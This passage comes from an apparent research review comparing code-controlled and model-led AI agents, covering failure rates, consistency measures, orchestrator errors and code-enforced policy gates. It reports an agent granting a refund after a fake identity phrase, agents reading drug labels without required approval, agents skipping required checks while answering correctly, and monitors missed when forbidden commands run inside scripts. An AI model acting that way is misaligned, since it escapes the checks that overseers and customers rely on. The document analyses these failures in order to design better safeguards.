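Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners and found that, of 60 deployed agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Such short runs limit the damage from a wrong control decision, but the figures don't show whether code or the model chose the steps.

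Teams found it harder to write rules for judging the results. In a smaller group of 31 responses, 74% used people to check the agent's work and 42% used fixed rules, and many combined methods. Pan and colleagues attribute this to work such as customer support and human resources, where a good answer requires judgement. A company may be able to specify every step in handling a support request but have no rule for judging whether the reply is good.

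In *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in 138 conference talks given by practitioners between September 2024 and September 2025. Speakers favoured predefined workflows for predictable tasks and end-to-end automation, and more autonomy for unpredictable work. The analysis gives no percentages.

Pan and colleagues, whose interviews and survey ended in November 2025, warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each design is. They recruited many participants through their own networks. The teams they studied deliberately restricted their agents, giving up some capability for reliability, and often adapted existing business processes. The figure of 16 out of 20 is therefore good evidence that companies can find useful work with a known procedure, but it probably overstates the share of all work that has one.

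## Whether code makes agents fail less often or only more predictably

The fourth premise of the case for code control is that code causes fewer new failures than it removes. Lwin and Kumar's COBOL translation experiment comes closest to testing this directly. Code control used far fewer tokens and got slightly more test cases right on average, but it produced more failed runs with all three models.

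### COBOL translation under two kinds of control

Both versions ran in ATLAS, a single-agent translation system. Under code control, the model wrote the Python, and a program then applied the edits, validated the result and ran the tests, always in the same order and with a limited number of retries. Under model control, the same model with the same tools chose what to run next, how to respond to a failed test, and when to finish.

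The programs came from the NIST COBOL85 Test Suite, a standard set for checking conformance to the 1985 version of the language. There were 382 of them, averaging about 1,200 lines, with test cases for features such as arithmetic, sorting and file access. Lwin and Kumar translated each program several times and reported four measures:

- **Average correctness:** the share of test cases on which the Python and the original COBOL give the same output.
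- **Fully successful runs:** the share of runs in which the Python runs without an error and passes every test.
- **Worst 5%:** the correctness that all but the worst 5% of a program's runs reach, averaged over programs.
- **Worst tenth:** the average correctness of the worst 10% of a program's runs, again averaged over programs.

| Model | Control | Average correctness | Fully successful runs | Worst 5% | Worst tenth |
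|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 96.6% | 90.2% | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 96.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 96.9% | 91.0% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 96.4% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Code | 96.1% | 87.2% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Model | 95.8% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 93.4% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.2% of runs failed under model control and 9.8% under code control, an increase of about 20%. The increase was 43% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 36% for Grok-Code-Fast-1. The removable share is therefore negative for all three models if we count failed runs instead of failed tasks.

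Code control could still have the higher average correctness because its failed runs got fewer tests wrong. A successful run passes every test, so only failed runs lower the average. With Claude, the average failed run got about 35% of its tests wrong under code control and 44% under model control. The figures were 34% and 57% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and 30% and 45% for Grok. A company can't replace its payroll program with a translation that fails even one test, but an engineer will probably have less to repair in one that fails fewer.

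### Retries and missing error bars

Model control may have succeeded more often because the model was free to keep trying. After a failed test, it could try another repair, or a different kind of repair, while the fixed pipeline stopped at its limit. The token counts fit this explanation. On the more complex groups of programs, model control often used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens, compared with roughly 400,000 to 700,000 for code control. Across the suite, code control used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens.

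If the extra attempts made the difference, a fixed loop with a higher retry limit might succeed just as often. Lwin and Kumar did not compare a fixed loop with model-chosen repairs at equal budgets, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of repairs from the effect of the model's freedom to choose them.

The differences are also small. In one pass through the 382 programs, code control would produce about six more failures with Claude, ten more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 13 more with Grok. Lwin and Kumar don't say how many times they repeated each program and give no error bars, so some of this could be chance. Even if there were no real difference, all three models would differ in the same direction one time in four. Code control's advantage in average correctness is at most half a percentage point, and some of that could be chance too.

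The evidence that code control made results less variable comes mostly from one model, Grok. Its worst 5% fell 1.0 point below the average under code control and 1.7 points below it under model control. With Claude, the gaps were 0.7 and 0.8 points. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they were 0.7 and 0.6, so model control was slightly steadier.

The paper's abstract mentions comparable accuracy, better worst cases, lower variability and token savings, but not the lower rate of fully successful runs, which Lwin and Kumar report and discuss only in the body. Another table, which compares one final translation per program, is hard to use because its rows don't match its printed totals. The rows add up to 9,084 passed tests for code control and 9,029 for model control, but the printed totals are 9,006 and 8,986. Lwin is affiliated with Astrio, the company that publishes the ATLAS code.

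The token savings are too large to seriously doubt. But the failure results don't support the fourth premise and are weak evidence against it, even though code control should do well on structured work like translation with an executable test suite.

### Success rate and consistency

An agent's success rate is the share of its runs that succeed, and its consistency is how often it gets the same outcome when it repeats the same task. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their runs on 100 tasks. The first always fails the same ten tasks, so users can rely on it for the other 90. The second has a 10% chance of failing any task on any run, so users can't fully rely on it for any of them.

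A measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k") separates them. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (2024), the customer-service benchmark, introduced it alongside the older pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs on a task, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

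With four successes in five runs, pass^2 is 6/10, because six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes. Pass@2 is 1, because every pair contains at least one. Of the two agents above, the one with fixed failures has a pass^8 of 90%, and the one with random failures has a pass^8 of 43%.

People sometimes estimate pass^k by raising the success rate to the power $k$. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that this works only when runs are independent, which they often are not. The estimate also fails for a benchmark average when tasks differ in difficulty. In *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), where agents fill in audit worksheets from a company's records, the best of eleven models passed 69% of its attempts. Raising 69% to the eighth power suggests that it would pass all eight attempts on about 5% of the tasks, but it did so on 44% (20 of 45).

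Success rates can also hide large differences in consistency. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or granting access to an application, running each task 20 times.

| Model | Average success | Success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

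Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on average success but by 30 points on success in all 20 attempts.

Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once. The remaining tasks, which it never solved, account for roughly 22% of its failed runs. The other 78% of failed runs were on tasks it had solved at least once, though some of those successes may have been luck. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) argues that keeping an agent to the usual sequence of tools helps most with such tasks, because the model can do the work but sometimes departs from that sequence. When a model fails every attempt, guidance about the sequence is less likely to give it the ability it lacks.

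The balance between repeated and intermittent failures varies between systems. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports three runs with each of three models, in which only seven tasks changed outcome for one model and 21 or 22 for each of the others. Most of the remaining failures happened every time, and the paper concludes that fixing them requires changing the system's design, because another attempt would fail too. However, a task that fails three times might still succeed on the fourth.

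In the COBOL experiment, many of the test failures recurred from run to run, whether code or the model was in control. With Claude under code control, the average run failed 3.4% of its tests, and the threshold for the worst 5% of runs was 4.1%. Under model control, the figures were 3.6% and 4.4%. If a program had usually translated perfectly and occasionally gone badly wrong, its worst runs would have been much further from its average, so some programs must have failed many of the same tests on nearly every run.

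These averages can't show how often a program switched between passing and failing. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that succeed on every run and those that don't, then counts how many change group when the system changes. Lwin and Kumar would need to report results for each program to allow the same comparison.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers don't judge a system by its average performance alone. They divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures:

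| Dimension | What the measures compare or count |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, the mix of actions, the order of actions, and the time and money used across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Success after tool faults, changes in data formats, and rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines both |
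| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results |

Outcome consistency is measured by running each task five times. If a share $p$ of those runs succeeds, the task scores $(2p-1)^2$, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

An agent can therefore be very consistent and still fail most of its tasks. The lowest-ranked of the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* completes 16.7% of its tasks and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while the top-ranked agent completes 74.6% and scores 0.83.

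The team corrected this formula in the final version of the paper. The earlier formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so a four-to-one split scored the same as a three-to-two split. Older quotations of these scores therefore understate how consistent the agents were.

The final version also added models released up to May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which leaves out safety. Reliability rose moderately on *τ-bench* and barely on *GAIA*, a set of open-ended research questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that *τ-bench*'s more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, but they mention other possible causes, such as the benchmarks' difficulty.

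This doesn't show that code control would have the same effect. Each benchmark was run with one harness, and the structure described belongs to the tasks. Newer models are still inconsistent on hard problems. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, five times on each of 100 software tasks selected for difficulty. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit on all five runs.

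### Does a steadier order of steps mean fewer failures?

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents repeat their mix of actions more consistently than their order, a pattern they call "what but not when". All 15 agents on the tracker score lower for order than for mix, by 0.09 to 0.19. The two scores use different formulas, so the size of the gap means little, but the pattern is relevant here because code can set the order of actions.

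Fixing the order of an agent's steps would prevent failures only if variation in that order causes them, and an agent can often read two files in either order without harm. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, attempt 19 tasks ten times each, and scored how similar each model's sequence of tools was across its ten runs of a task. Where the sequences were most alike, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they differed more. Variation in the details passed to the tools, such as search terms, did not predict errors.

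The 29-point difference does not show how much a fixed order would help. Yagubyan counted a run as an error if the agent left out a necessary tool, and leaving one out also changed the sequence. Vague requests also made the sequences vary more, and agents may well misunderstand such requests more often. Fixing the order in code would not make those requests clearer.

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested two small models on calculating expected loan losses and classifying contract clauses. Each task had four steps in a fixed order. In the first version, the agent was unconstrained and chose its own tool calls. In the second, code set the order, allowed one tool per step, checked each output and limited retries. The third also required the model to submit a plan in a set format before it could start.

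He ran each version 100 times and measured reproducibility as the share of runs whose full record matched the most common one:

| Task and model | Unconstrained agent | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract clauses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loan losses, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract clauses, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

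Fixing the order of the steps made the records significantly less reproducible in both contract tests. Dhage traced this to the wording of the plan, which the model wrote freely before it began. The model might write "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. When runs succeeded, the tools, steps and results were almost identical with or without the fixed order.

The checked plan solved the problem partly because the program logged a standard version of each plan that passed the check, instead of the model's own words, so differences in wording could no longer appear in the record. The abstract reports perfect reproducibility for all four combinations, but the table shows 98% for one of them, where the model twice failed to call the required tool.

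The agents succeeded in at least 97% of runs in every version, so code control could remove at most three failures per 100 runs. The experiment therefore can't show whether code control reduces failures on harder work. Reproducibility still went from 42% to 100% in one test, so measured consistency can rise a lot with little or no reduction in failures.

### What a predictable failure is worth

Predictable failures are easier to manage. Rabanser and colleagues compare two models with the same accuracy, one that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks and one that fails on different tasks each time. A company can debug the first model's failures or avoid giving it those tasks. Yagubyan says engineers need to reproduce a failure before they can trace its cause. Qiu and colleagues say the structure of their Source Code Agent makes failures easier to debug.

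Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds and fails on 100 of them. If the failures are exactly the refunds in foreign currencies, the company can send those to a person and let the agent handle the other 900, provided someone can recognise a foreign-currency refund before the agent starts. If the failures are scattered at random, the company has to check all 1,000 or accept the errors. Even when the agent fails on the same refunds every time, they are much harder to identify in advance if they have no visible feature in common.

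Finding the cause also doesn't guarantee a repair. An engineer can correct a wrong branch in the code once and fix every run that takes it. But if a program fails every time because the model misunderstands an unusual COBOL feature, the engineer may know where the problem is and still need a better model or a person to translate that part.

When tests are available, predictable failures are harder to work around than unpredictable ones. If an agent fails on different tasks each time, its owner can rerun it and keep a result that passes. This is why pass@k can be high when pass^k is low, as with Qwen3.8-27B. Rerunning a task that fails the same way every time only adds cost. Without tests, the owner may not notice a predictable failure, because repeated runs give the same wrong answer.

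A buyer who needs as many correct translations as possible would care more about the success rate than about consistency, but the extra successes in the COBOL experiment were expensive. For programs that handle sequential files, where the cost gap was largest, a successful translation cost more than $140 under model control and about $40 under code control. At those costs and the success rates in the table, translating 1,000 programs under model control would cost at least $90,000 more and yield 16 to 34 more successes, depending on the model. Each additional success would cost roughly $2,700 to $5,800, though this estimate is rough because the success rates cover the whole suite and the cost gap is smaller for other programs. If an engineer could repair a failed translation for less, code control would be the better choice despite its higher failure rate.

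That calculation assumes that a failed translation does no harm before someone repairs it, which is reasonable when tests catch it first. An agent that sends payments without review has no such protection. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because a person who reviews the output can catch an inconsistent result. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable. For example, a brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is not very useful.

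*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum for each measure before testing and not combining the measures into one score, so that high consistency can't make up for a low success rate. In the COBOL experiment, a buyer who required 90% of runs to succeed fully would accept Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under either kind of control. They would accept Grok-Code-Fast-1 under model control, at 90.6%, but reject it under code control, at 87.2%, even though code control gave Grok better worst-case results.

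## When an orchestrator causes failures of its own

In the COBOL experiment, slightly more runs failed under code control than under model control. Dennis and colleagues found a much wider gap in the same direction when they compared customer-service agents. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 either under a LangGraph orchestrator or with the whole procedure in its prompt. The orchestrated agent failed in 100 of 600 conversations, and the agent with the procedure in its prompt failed in 34.

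### The same flowchart outside and inside the prompt

Besides the travel-booking and insurance procedures, they used a 14-node procedure for technical support on the video-calling service Zoom. They ran each version through 200 simulated conversations per procedure. Claude Sonnet also played the customer, with a set of wishes and a temperament but no knowledge of the flowchart.

The orchestrator supplied one node's instructions at a time and used an extra model call at every fork, while the other version needed only one call per reply.

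Dennis and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet grade each conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without telling it which version had produced the conversation. The task success criterion measured whether the agent followed the procedure to one of its end points. These included handing the case to a person and closing it because the customer gave up. Dennis and colleagues counted a task success score of 3 or less as a failure.

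| Procedure | Version | Failed | Model calls per conversation | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Orchestrator | 24.0% | 10.8 | $0.077 |
| Travel | Prompt | 11.5% | 8.7 | $0.103 |
| Zoom | Orchestrator | 9.0% | 9.4 | $0.054 |
| Zoom | Prompt | 0.5% | 6.9 | $0.076 |
| Insurance | Orchestrator | 17.0% | 17.3 | $0.174 |
| Insurance | Prompt | 5.0% | 10.0 | $0.223 |

The orchestrator needed more calls but cost less because each call had a shorter prompt. At these prices, the longer prompt cost between 21 and 41 cents for each failure it avoided.

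A Claude judge may give higher scores to text that Claude wrote freely, so Dennis and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade all 1,200 conversations again. Claude had scored the prompt version higher in all 15 comparisons (five criteria for each of three procedures). GPT-4.1 scored it significantly higher in 11 and never scored the orchestrator significantly higher. The prompt version's advantage in naturalness almost disappeared, but its advantage in task success remained for all three procedures.

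The failure rates in the table use Claude's scores. GPT-4.1 scored travel more leniently. From its average scores, at most 31 orchestrated conversations and 11 of the others can have scored 3 or less, compared with 48 and 23 under Claude. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size.

The prompts may also have favoured the version with the whole procedure. Its prompt included instructions to continue to an end point and to sound natural, and the judges scored both qualities. The orchestrated prompts that Dennis and colleagues print include no instruction to reach an end point.

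### Lost threads, wrong branches and loops

Dennis and colleagues give several reasons for the orchestrator's failures. For each reply, the model received the instructions for only one node, so it could not plan around the rest of the procedure. A wrong branch also affected every later step. If the orchestrator misclassified an insurance claim at the start, the agent asked the wrong questions and then assessed the wrong coverage. Other conversations looped or jumped to an end point before the customer had what they needed.

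The design of the forks may have contributed. At one travel node, the model had to decide whether any required information was missing and, if so, ask for it. A separate call then repeated that judgement to choose the branch. If the two judgements differed, the agent could ask for the travel dates and then move on to the node that presents holiday options.

One of the printed conversations shows a loop. A customer reports that his car hit a deer, and the orchestrator moves to a node for collecting details he has already given. The conversation never reaches a settlement.

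The other two examples are less convincing. In the travel conversation, the agent treats €2,600 as the budget for four people, and Dennis and colleagues say the architecture lost the detail that it was per person. But the simulated customer had written "€2600 total for 4 people" before insisting that the amount was per person. In the Zoom example, both agents suggest checking the microphone permission. One simulated customer finds that the browser lacks permission, while the other replies that Chrome already has it, so the second agent faces a different problem.

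Accidents like these could happen in either version, so they probably don't explain the gap in failure rates. But they make it harder to tell which mechanism caused the gap, and Dennis and colleagues don't count the failures due to each one.

### A fixed graph with sampled branches

The orchestrator moved the control decisions at the forks into separate model calls, about two in an average travel conversation and between three and four in an average insurance one, judging by the numbers of calls and turns. The model chose the branch in both versions, and it did better when it could see the whole procedure. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about orchestration in which code makes every control decision.

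LangGraph can choose between branches without calling a model. LangChain's *Graph API* describes the connections between nodes as fixed or conditional, and a condition can be ordinary code. In the travel procedure, for example, a model could fill in the four required fields (destination, dates, number of travellers and budget), and code could check whether any were empty. The model might still fill in a field wrongly, and no field would reliably show that a customer was having second thoughts.

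Defenders of orchestration can't dismiss the design as unrealistic, though, because Google's refund process and Microsoft's document review also choose the branch based on a model's verdict. Nor can they easily call the tasks unsuitable. Runkle and Chase (2026), in *3 Years of Graph Engineering with LangGraph*, say that predictable structure suits a graph, and their example is a support agent that classifies an issue before answering or escalating. They recommend against graphs for open-ended research, where LangChain replaced its own fixed workflow with a more model-led loop.

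A misrouted task can also miss the one step that could have caught a problem. *EAIR* (2026), a study of multi-agent company workflows, includes a contract review in which only one reviewer has the policy needed to judge the decisive issue. The workflow bypassed that reviewer in 149 of 240 episodes (62%). This figure does not estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because the study examines conditions that contribute to them. The study also found that later steps can stop an error before it reaches the final result.

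### When code can read the branch from a tool

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result for a program that chose the branches itself. The study compared two customer-service agents on procedures for loans, online shopping and telecommunications. One agent had the whole procedure and every tool in its prompt. The other saw one node of the procedure at a time, with only that node's tools, and code picked the next node by checking a tool's output, such as whether the field `riskLevel` was "acceptable".

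A conversation scored zero if the agent left out a required tool call, added one or made the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, the score was the share of details it passed to the tools correctly. These are the averages for GPT-4o:

| Situation | Whole procedure in prompt | Code chooses the next node |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer leaves out information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

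The orchestrator made no difference when everything worked, but it helped when a result was missing. The agent with the whole procedure often carried on to steps that depended on the missing result, whereas the orchestrated agent stopped. Averaged across the three subject areas, GPT-4o scored 0.717 with the orchestrator and 0.564 without it. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.649 with the orchestrator, which was also higher than GPT-4o's score without it.

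The models date from 2024. The score doesn't measure whether the conversation was coherent, and Dennis and colleagues found some of their largest differences in coherence. The orchestrated version also changed the prompts and the available tools, so the gain may not come from the branching alone. Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which uses this design for more than 6,000 calls a day.

Both results can be right. Dennis and colleagues gave their agents no tools, so their orchestrator had no tool results to check, and they accept that orchestration may help in tasks with tools. An orchestrator seems more likely to help when code can choose the next branch from data than when another model call has to infer it from a conversation.

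Coded branches can still fail when a developer hasn't anticipated a combination of problems. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) tested a static workflow in 19 scenarios. When faults coincided, the workflow had three silent failures, in which it reported success although the result was wrong. The paper's router searches for another working path when a tool fails and calls a model only if it finds none. It handled all 19 scenarios correctly with nine model calls.

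### What a later step doesn't receive

A program can run every step in the right order and still cause failures by passing too little information between them. Suppose the task is to find how many stamps Ann has, given that she has three times as many as Ben and they have 48 together. If the first step passes on only "3, 48, how many does Ann have?", the next step can't determine what the 3 refers to.

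Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *The Decomposition Tax* with a fixed four-step pipeline for mathematics problems. In one version, each step after the first received only the previous step's output, while in the other it also received the original problem. The model, the order of the steps and the instructions for each step were the same in both versions.

With Google's Gemma 3 12B, the first version solved 15.0% of the problems on *MATH-500*, a standard test, and the second solved 55.5%. A single call to the same model, without the pipeline, solved 79.5%. Missing information therefore explains much of the first version's shortfall, but splitting up the work seems to have lowered the score further.

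A longer prompt alone did not help. On another set of problems, Bu and colleagues replaced almost every word of the original problem with blanks, and accuracy did not recover. Changing what one step passed to the next helped a lot. When they told the first step of a three-step pipeline to list the quantities and "every relationship stated between them", the accuracy loss for Gemma 3 12B fell from 36.5 points to 7.0.

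If only one step can see the original problem again, it should be the one after the information disappears. In a test with one such gap, restoring the problem to the step after the gap recovered 23.5 points of accuracy for Gemma 3 12B, while restoring it to the step before lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Restoring it after the gap worked better for all seven models tested.

The models were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters, and these problems don't need a pipeline. Still, 17 of 20 models showed a clear loss on *MATH-500*, and the newer Gemma 4 12B lost 37.0 points. The customer-service orchestrator probably lost less at each step, because it kept the conversation history and left out only the rest of the procedure.

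A fixed order can preserve this information. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) studies a design in which one agent plays each role of a workflow in turn within a single conversation, so later roles can use the earlier work. But this design brings back the long prompts that Qi and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Model-led agents can lose information too. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a diagnostic agent whose harness shortens tool results before the model reads them and later drops old turns. If one part of the agent finds the cause of a fault but doesn't pass it to the part that writes the verdict, the finding is lost.

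### Right answers without the required checks

Dennis and colleagues' judges looked only at conversations. They could not penalise an agent for skipping an identity check or approving a forbidden payment, because the agents had no tools for either. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested procedures that required tool calls. Agents received either the whole procedure in the prompt or one step at a time from a tool. The tool released the next step after the model reported finishing the current one.

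The three more capable models were 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points less accurate when they received one step at a time. The largest losses came in procedures with many branches, which Schabert and Peters attribute to the model's inability to look ahead. In a trial run of a customer-service procedure, the steps had the model consider escalating a case before checking whether it was resolved, and accuracy was 14 points lower than with the whole procedure in the prompt. After the order was corrected, the gap was 4 points.

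However, the whole-procedure version reached some of its correct answers without calling most of the required tools. On a task that involved vetting businesses, Kimi K2.5 gave 71 correct answers in 90 attempts when its prompt contained the whole procedure, but for 34 of those it had called fewer than half of the required tools. Given one step at a time, it gave only 54 correct answers but called at least half of the tools for every one. An evaluator who saw only the answers would prefer the whole-procedure version, but an auditor might prefer the step-by-step version because it ran more of the checks.

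Releasing the steps one by one did not guarantee that the model carried them out. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool call instead of half, a smaller share of Kimi's runs met the standard with separate steps (83%) than with the whole procedure (89%). They warn that this stricter measure is unreliable because the benchmark doesn't record exactly which tools each case needs.

Defenders of orchestration can fairly object that Dennis and colleagues' experiment included no hard rules. But a prompt may enforce many rules reasonably well. In another customer-service test, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) found that agents correctly blocked 94% of forbidden requests when the rules were in the prompt and 98% when they were in code.

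### Longer instructions and broken formats

An orchestrator often needs each reply in a particular format so that code can use it in the next step. *It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) found that extra instructions can make capable models break that format. Cho uses "harness" to mean the text of the prompt, so the paper did not test control by code.

There were 24 small tasks, such as reading files, editing them and repairing code, and three prompts. The light prompt gave a role and the task. The balanced one added a four-stage process and a list of permitted files. The strict one had six stages, success criteria and instructions for checking the work. These are the numbers of tasks completed by two capable models:

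| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with extended reasoning | 21 | 18 | 22 |

Under the balanced and strict prompts, 25 of the two models' 26 failures were format errors. Cho suggests that instructions to plan, check and report lead a model to describe its work when it should return only data. Gemini still completed every task in the two categories that involved editing or repairing a single file.

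Qwen did best with the strict prompt, so stricter instructions did not hurt both models. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so the differences in Qwen's results could easily be due to chance. Gemini's drop from 23 to 14 is harder to attribute to chance. Cho recommends putting the format instruction at the end of the prompt or having code extract the data from a longer reply. Either change might prevent many of these failures without changing what controls the steps.

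### Exact tools with the model in charge

Another option is to let the model lead, as Wensel does, with ordinary programs for the parts that need exact results. The model keeps the whole task in view, and no separate call has to choose a branch. His tools include:

- **Lookups:** Arcaneum searches a collection of documents and code, so the model doesn't have to fill its prompt with files to find one fact.
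- **Next steps:** Intrastate returns the next state of a workflow. If the result is ambiguous or the tool fails, the model can use its wider context to recover.
- **Writes:** With Retrofit, the model states an intention, such as renaming a database column. The program then writes the commands that make the change or reverse it.

*Compile, Then Page* measures the effect of a similar tool, which tracks the model's place in a customer-service procedure. The test compared three ways of showing the procedure to DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 819 tasks:

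| What the prompt contained | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The whole procedure | 88.2% |
| The current part first, then the whole procedure | 91.0% |
| Only the current part | 92.9% |

Most of the improvement came from tracking the current part and putting it first, and hiding the other parts added a little more. This counts against the idea that a model always does worse when it sees only one step. Nearly all the gain was on requests the agent should refuse. On requests it should carry out, the scores were 91.7%, 90.3% and 91.0%.

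The same method badly hurt weaker models. GPT-4o-mini passed 75.2% of banking tasks with the whole procedure in its prompt, but 48.8% when it had the tool and saw only the current part of the procedure. It often kept making checks after completing the customer's request. The program records actions that a model takes out of turn but doesn't block them, so an agent can still make a payment before checking the account.

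## Rules that code can enforce whatever the model does

If the program blocked the early payment instead of only recording it, no payment could go out before the account check, whatever the model did. This claim is narrower than saying that code reduces failures, because the customer may still get a wrong answer or no answer. But where a wrong payment does more harm than an unfinished request, preventing the payment can matter more than the success rate.

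### What a gate guarantees

The model only proposes actions, and the harness carries them out, so a gate can stand between the two. Let $a$ be the proposed action and $s$ the state that the code can observe. The gate is a fixed rule $g(s,a)$ that returns "allow" or "deny", and the harness executes $a$ only if the result is "allow". Whatever text the model produces, a forbidden action can't happen as long as three conditions hold:

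1. The rule is right, meaning that it denies every action the company wants to forbid.
2. Every route to the action passes through the gate.
3. The state that the gate reads is true.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee on these terms for FORGE, a program that checks an agent's actions against written rules before they take effect. Some rules check permissions, such as one that stops an agent from reading files above its security clearance. Others require actions to happen in a certain order. In one set-up, a coding agent can't upload its code to the shared repository until security scans have covered its latest edits.

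The order rule only prevents the agent from uploading unscanned code. The agent may still skip the scan and stop without uploading anything. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, notes that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure, so task completion needs a separate check.

In one of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, a gate stopped rule violations without changing how often the agents succeeded. Several agents worked together to judge whether a drug was linked to a health outcome, and they needed a supervisor's approval before reading official drug labels. They read labels without approval 40 times over 15 trials when there was no gate, and never when there was one. They gave the right answer in all 15 trials either way.

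Gates can also raise the success rate. On *τ²-Bench*, a successor to *τ-bench*, Palumbo and colleagues gave three models the company's rules in the prompt, with and without a gate that enforced them. With the gate, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, so failures fell by about 27% and 8%. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse on airline tasks with the gate.

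Nearly all the airline gain came from 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model, those in which the gate blocked at least one action. Success on those rose by 31 points. A blocked agent also received a message about the refusal and could try something else, so the gain comes from the block and the explanation together.

### Salesforce's identity check

Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes how Salesforce, a business software company, moved one such decision out of the model. An engineer testing an early refund agent typed "my very valid and very verified email" where the agent expected proof of identity. The agent accepted the phrase and prepared to issue the refund.

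Salesforce now represents such a process as a graph. The run can move from the identity step to the refund step only when a verification function returns success. The model still talks to the customer, but it no longer decides whether they have proved their identity. Mui suggests asking how much "subjectiveness" each step can tolerate. Verifying an identity should involve none, while asking for an order number in a friendly way can involve a lot.

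In Google's refund process, by contrast, the branch depends on a model's verdict, so a customer who persuades the model can still get the refund. Salesforce does use models to route requests between specialised agents. A routing mistake might leave a customer without a refund they are owed, but it can't produce an unverified refund if every path to the refund step goes through verification.

Mui describes what Salesforce says it built but gives no failure rates from before or after the change, so his account isn't evidence of results. He also doesn't say what the function checks. If it checked only that the customer had typed a well-formed email address, anyone who knew the address could pass. Requiring a code sent to that address would give better evidence of identity, but someone else with access to the customer's inbox could still pass.

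### Wrong rules, other routes and false records

Companies usually have their rules only in prose, which has to be translated into formal rules before code can enforce them. Palumbo and colleagues use a language model for this, but they warn that it may leave out a clause or add one that isn't in the original. They recommend checking that each requirement has a rule and that each rule comes from a requirement.

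The second condition is hard to meet when an agent can run other programs. Suppose a gate looks for a forbidden command in the agent's tool calls. If the agent runs a script that contains the command, the tool call shows only the script's name. *ActPlane* (2026) compares ways of enforcing rules on 190 agent runs. Three systems that check tool calls each caught between 34% and 40% of the violations, and almost none of those that happened inside another program.

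ActPlane enforces rules in the operating system, where it can monitor what other programs do, and it caught 77.2%. The test also covered translating written policies into rules, so some of the misses may come from wrong rules rather than actions that bypassed the check.

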